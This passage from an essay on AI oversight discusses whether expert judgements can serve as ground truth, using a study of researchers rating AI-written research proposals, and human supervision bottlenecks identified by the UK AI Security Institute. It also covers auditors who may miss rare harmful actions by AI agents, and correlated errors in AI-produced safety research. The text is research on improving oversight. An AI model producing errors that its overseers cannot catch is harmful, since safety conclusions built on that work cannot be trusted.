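Sandwiching assumes that the experts are right. This is safe when a simulator can check whether a ball fell too slowly, but less safe for judgements about research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers rated each group of proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Before the discussion, their preferences between two proposals matched another researcher's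 an estimated 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Afterwards, preferences held with strong confidence matched those of researchers from the other pair 68% of the time.

To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only strong preferences in which the two proposals differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. That left 92 comparisons, with estimated agreement of 77%. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time.

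The researchers disagreed about how well particular techniques would work, in some cases because someone had misread a proposal. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also lead people to agree on something false, and there is no simulator to show which has happened. A model that matched the researchers perfectly would have learned their preferences, including any mistakes they shared. The answers to such a test are much less certain than the label on a simulated clip.

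### Human error as a research subject

In 2019, Irving and Askell called for social scientists to join AI safety research. They suspected that debate would correct judges' biases if the judges were above some threshold of ability, but would otherwise make those biases worse. They proposed experiments to find out how good people are as judges, whether training helps, and whether researchers can identify "superjudges". They modeled this on forecasting research, which had found that some amateurs consistently predicted world events better than many professionals.

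Irving later contributed to a broader account at the UK's AI Security Institute. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names five bottlenecks in human supervision. We can learn about some of them from experiments on physics ratings, as the table suggests.

| Bottleneck | What physics ratings can show |
|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | People accept shadows that point the wrong way, and the type of motion affects what they notice |
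| Plural and contested values | Very little, because physical laws don't depend on values |
| Limited attention and throughput | People overlook events while they attend to something else |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | People often predict wrongly what a ball would do if someone cut its cord |
| Expertise-limited verification | Most people don't know how long a fall should take, or which of two wheels should roll faster |

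AISI's research agenda treats the problem as designing a procedure that gives good results even though the people in it make mistakes. One of its questions is whether people can tell when an AI system is trustworthy from signs such as tone or confidence, as they sometimes can with human experts. Another concerns people who audit the actions of AI agents. Nearly all of those actions will be harmless, so the low-prevalence effect found in baggage screening may make auditors miss the rare harmful one.

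Bowkis and colleagues, also at the institute, argue that when AI agents do much of the research on whether their successors are safe, the work could contain serious errors even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Besides the errors that remain after training on approval, the agents may make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, or give arguments that people can't follow.

Correct studies can also lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. The chance that all ten are mistaken is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but at least 20% if they all depend on a single assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. AI agents with the same training could easily share such an assumption, and so could the people who review their work.

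Scientists often correct mistakes they share. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, and later experiments and theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on this kind of correction for AI safety, because they might discover a shared mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

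They see two main ways to train agents for work that people judge badly. One is to break the work into parts that people can judge more reliably, as debate tries to do. The other is to train agents on related tasks that are easier to check and rely on what they learn to carry over to the harder work. Physics clips could test the second approach on a small scale. Researchers could train an AI judge only on vanishing objects and other violations that people label well, then test it on falls and collisions whose correct speeds they know from a simulator.
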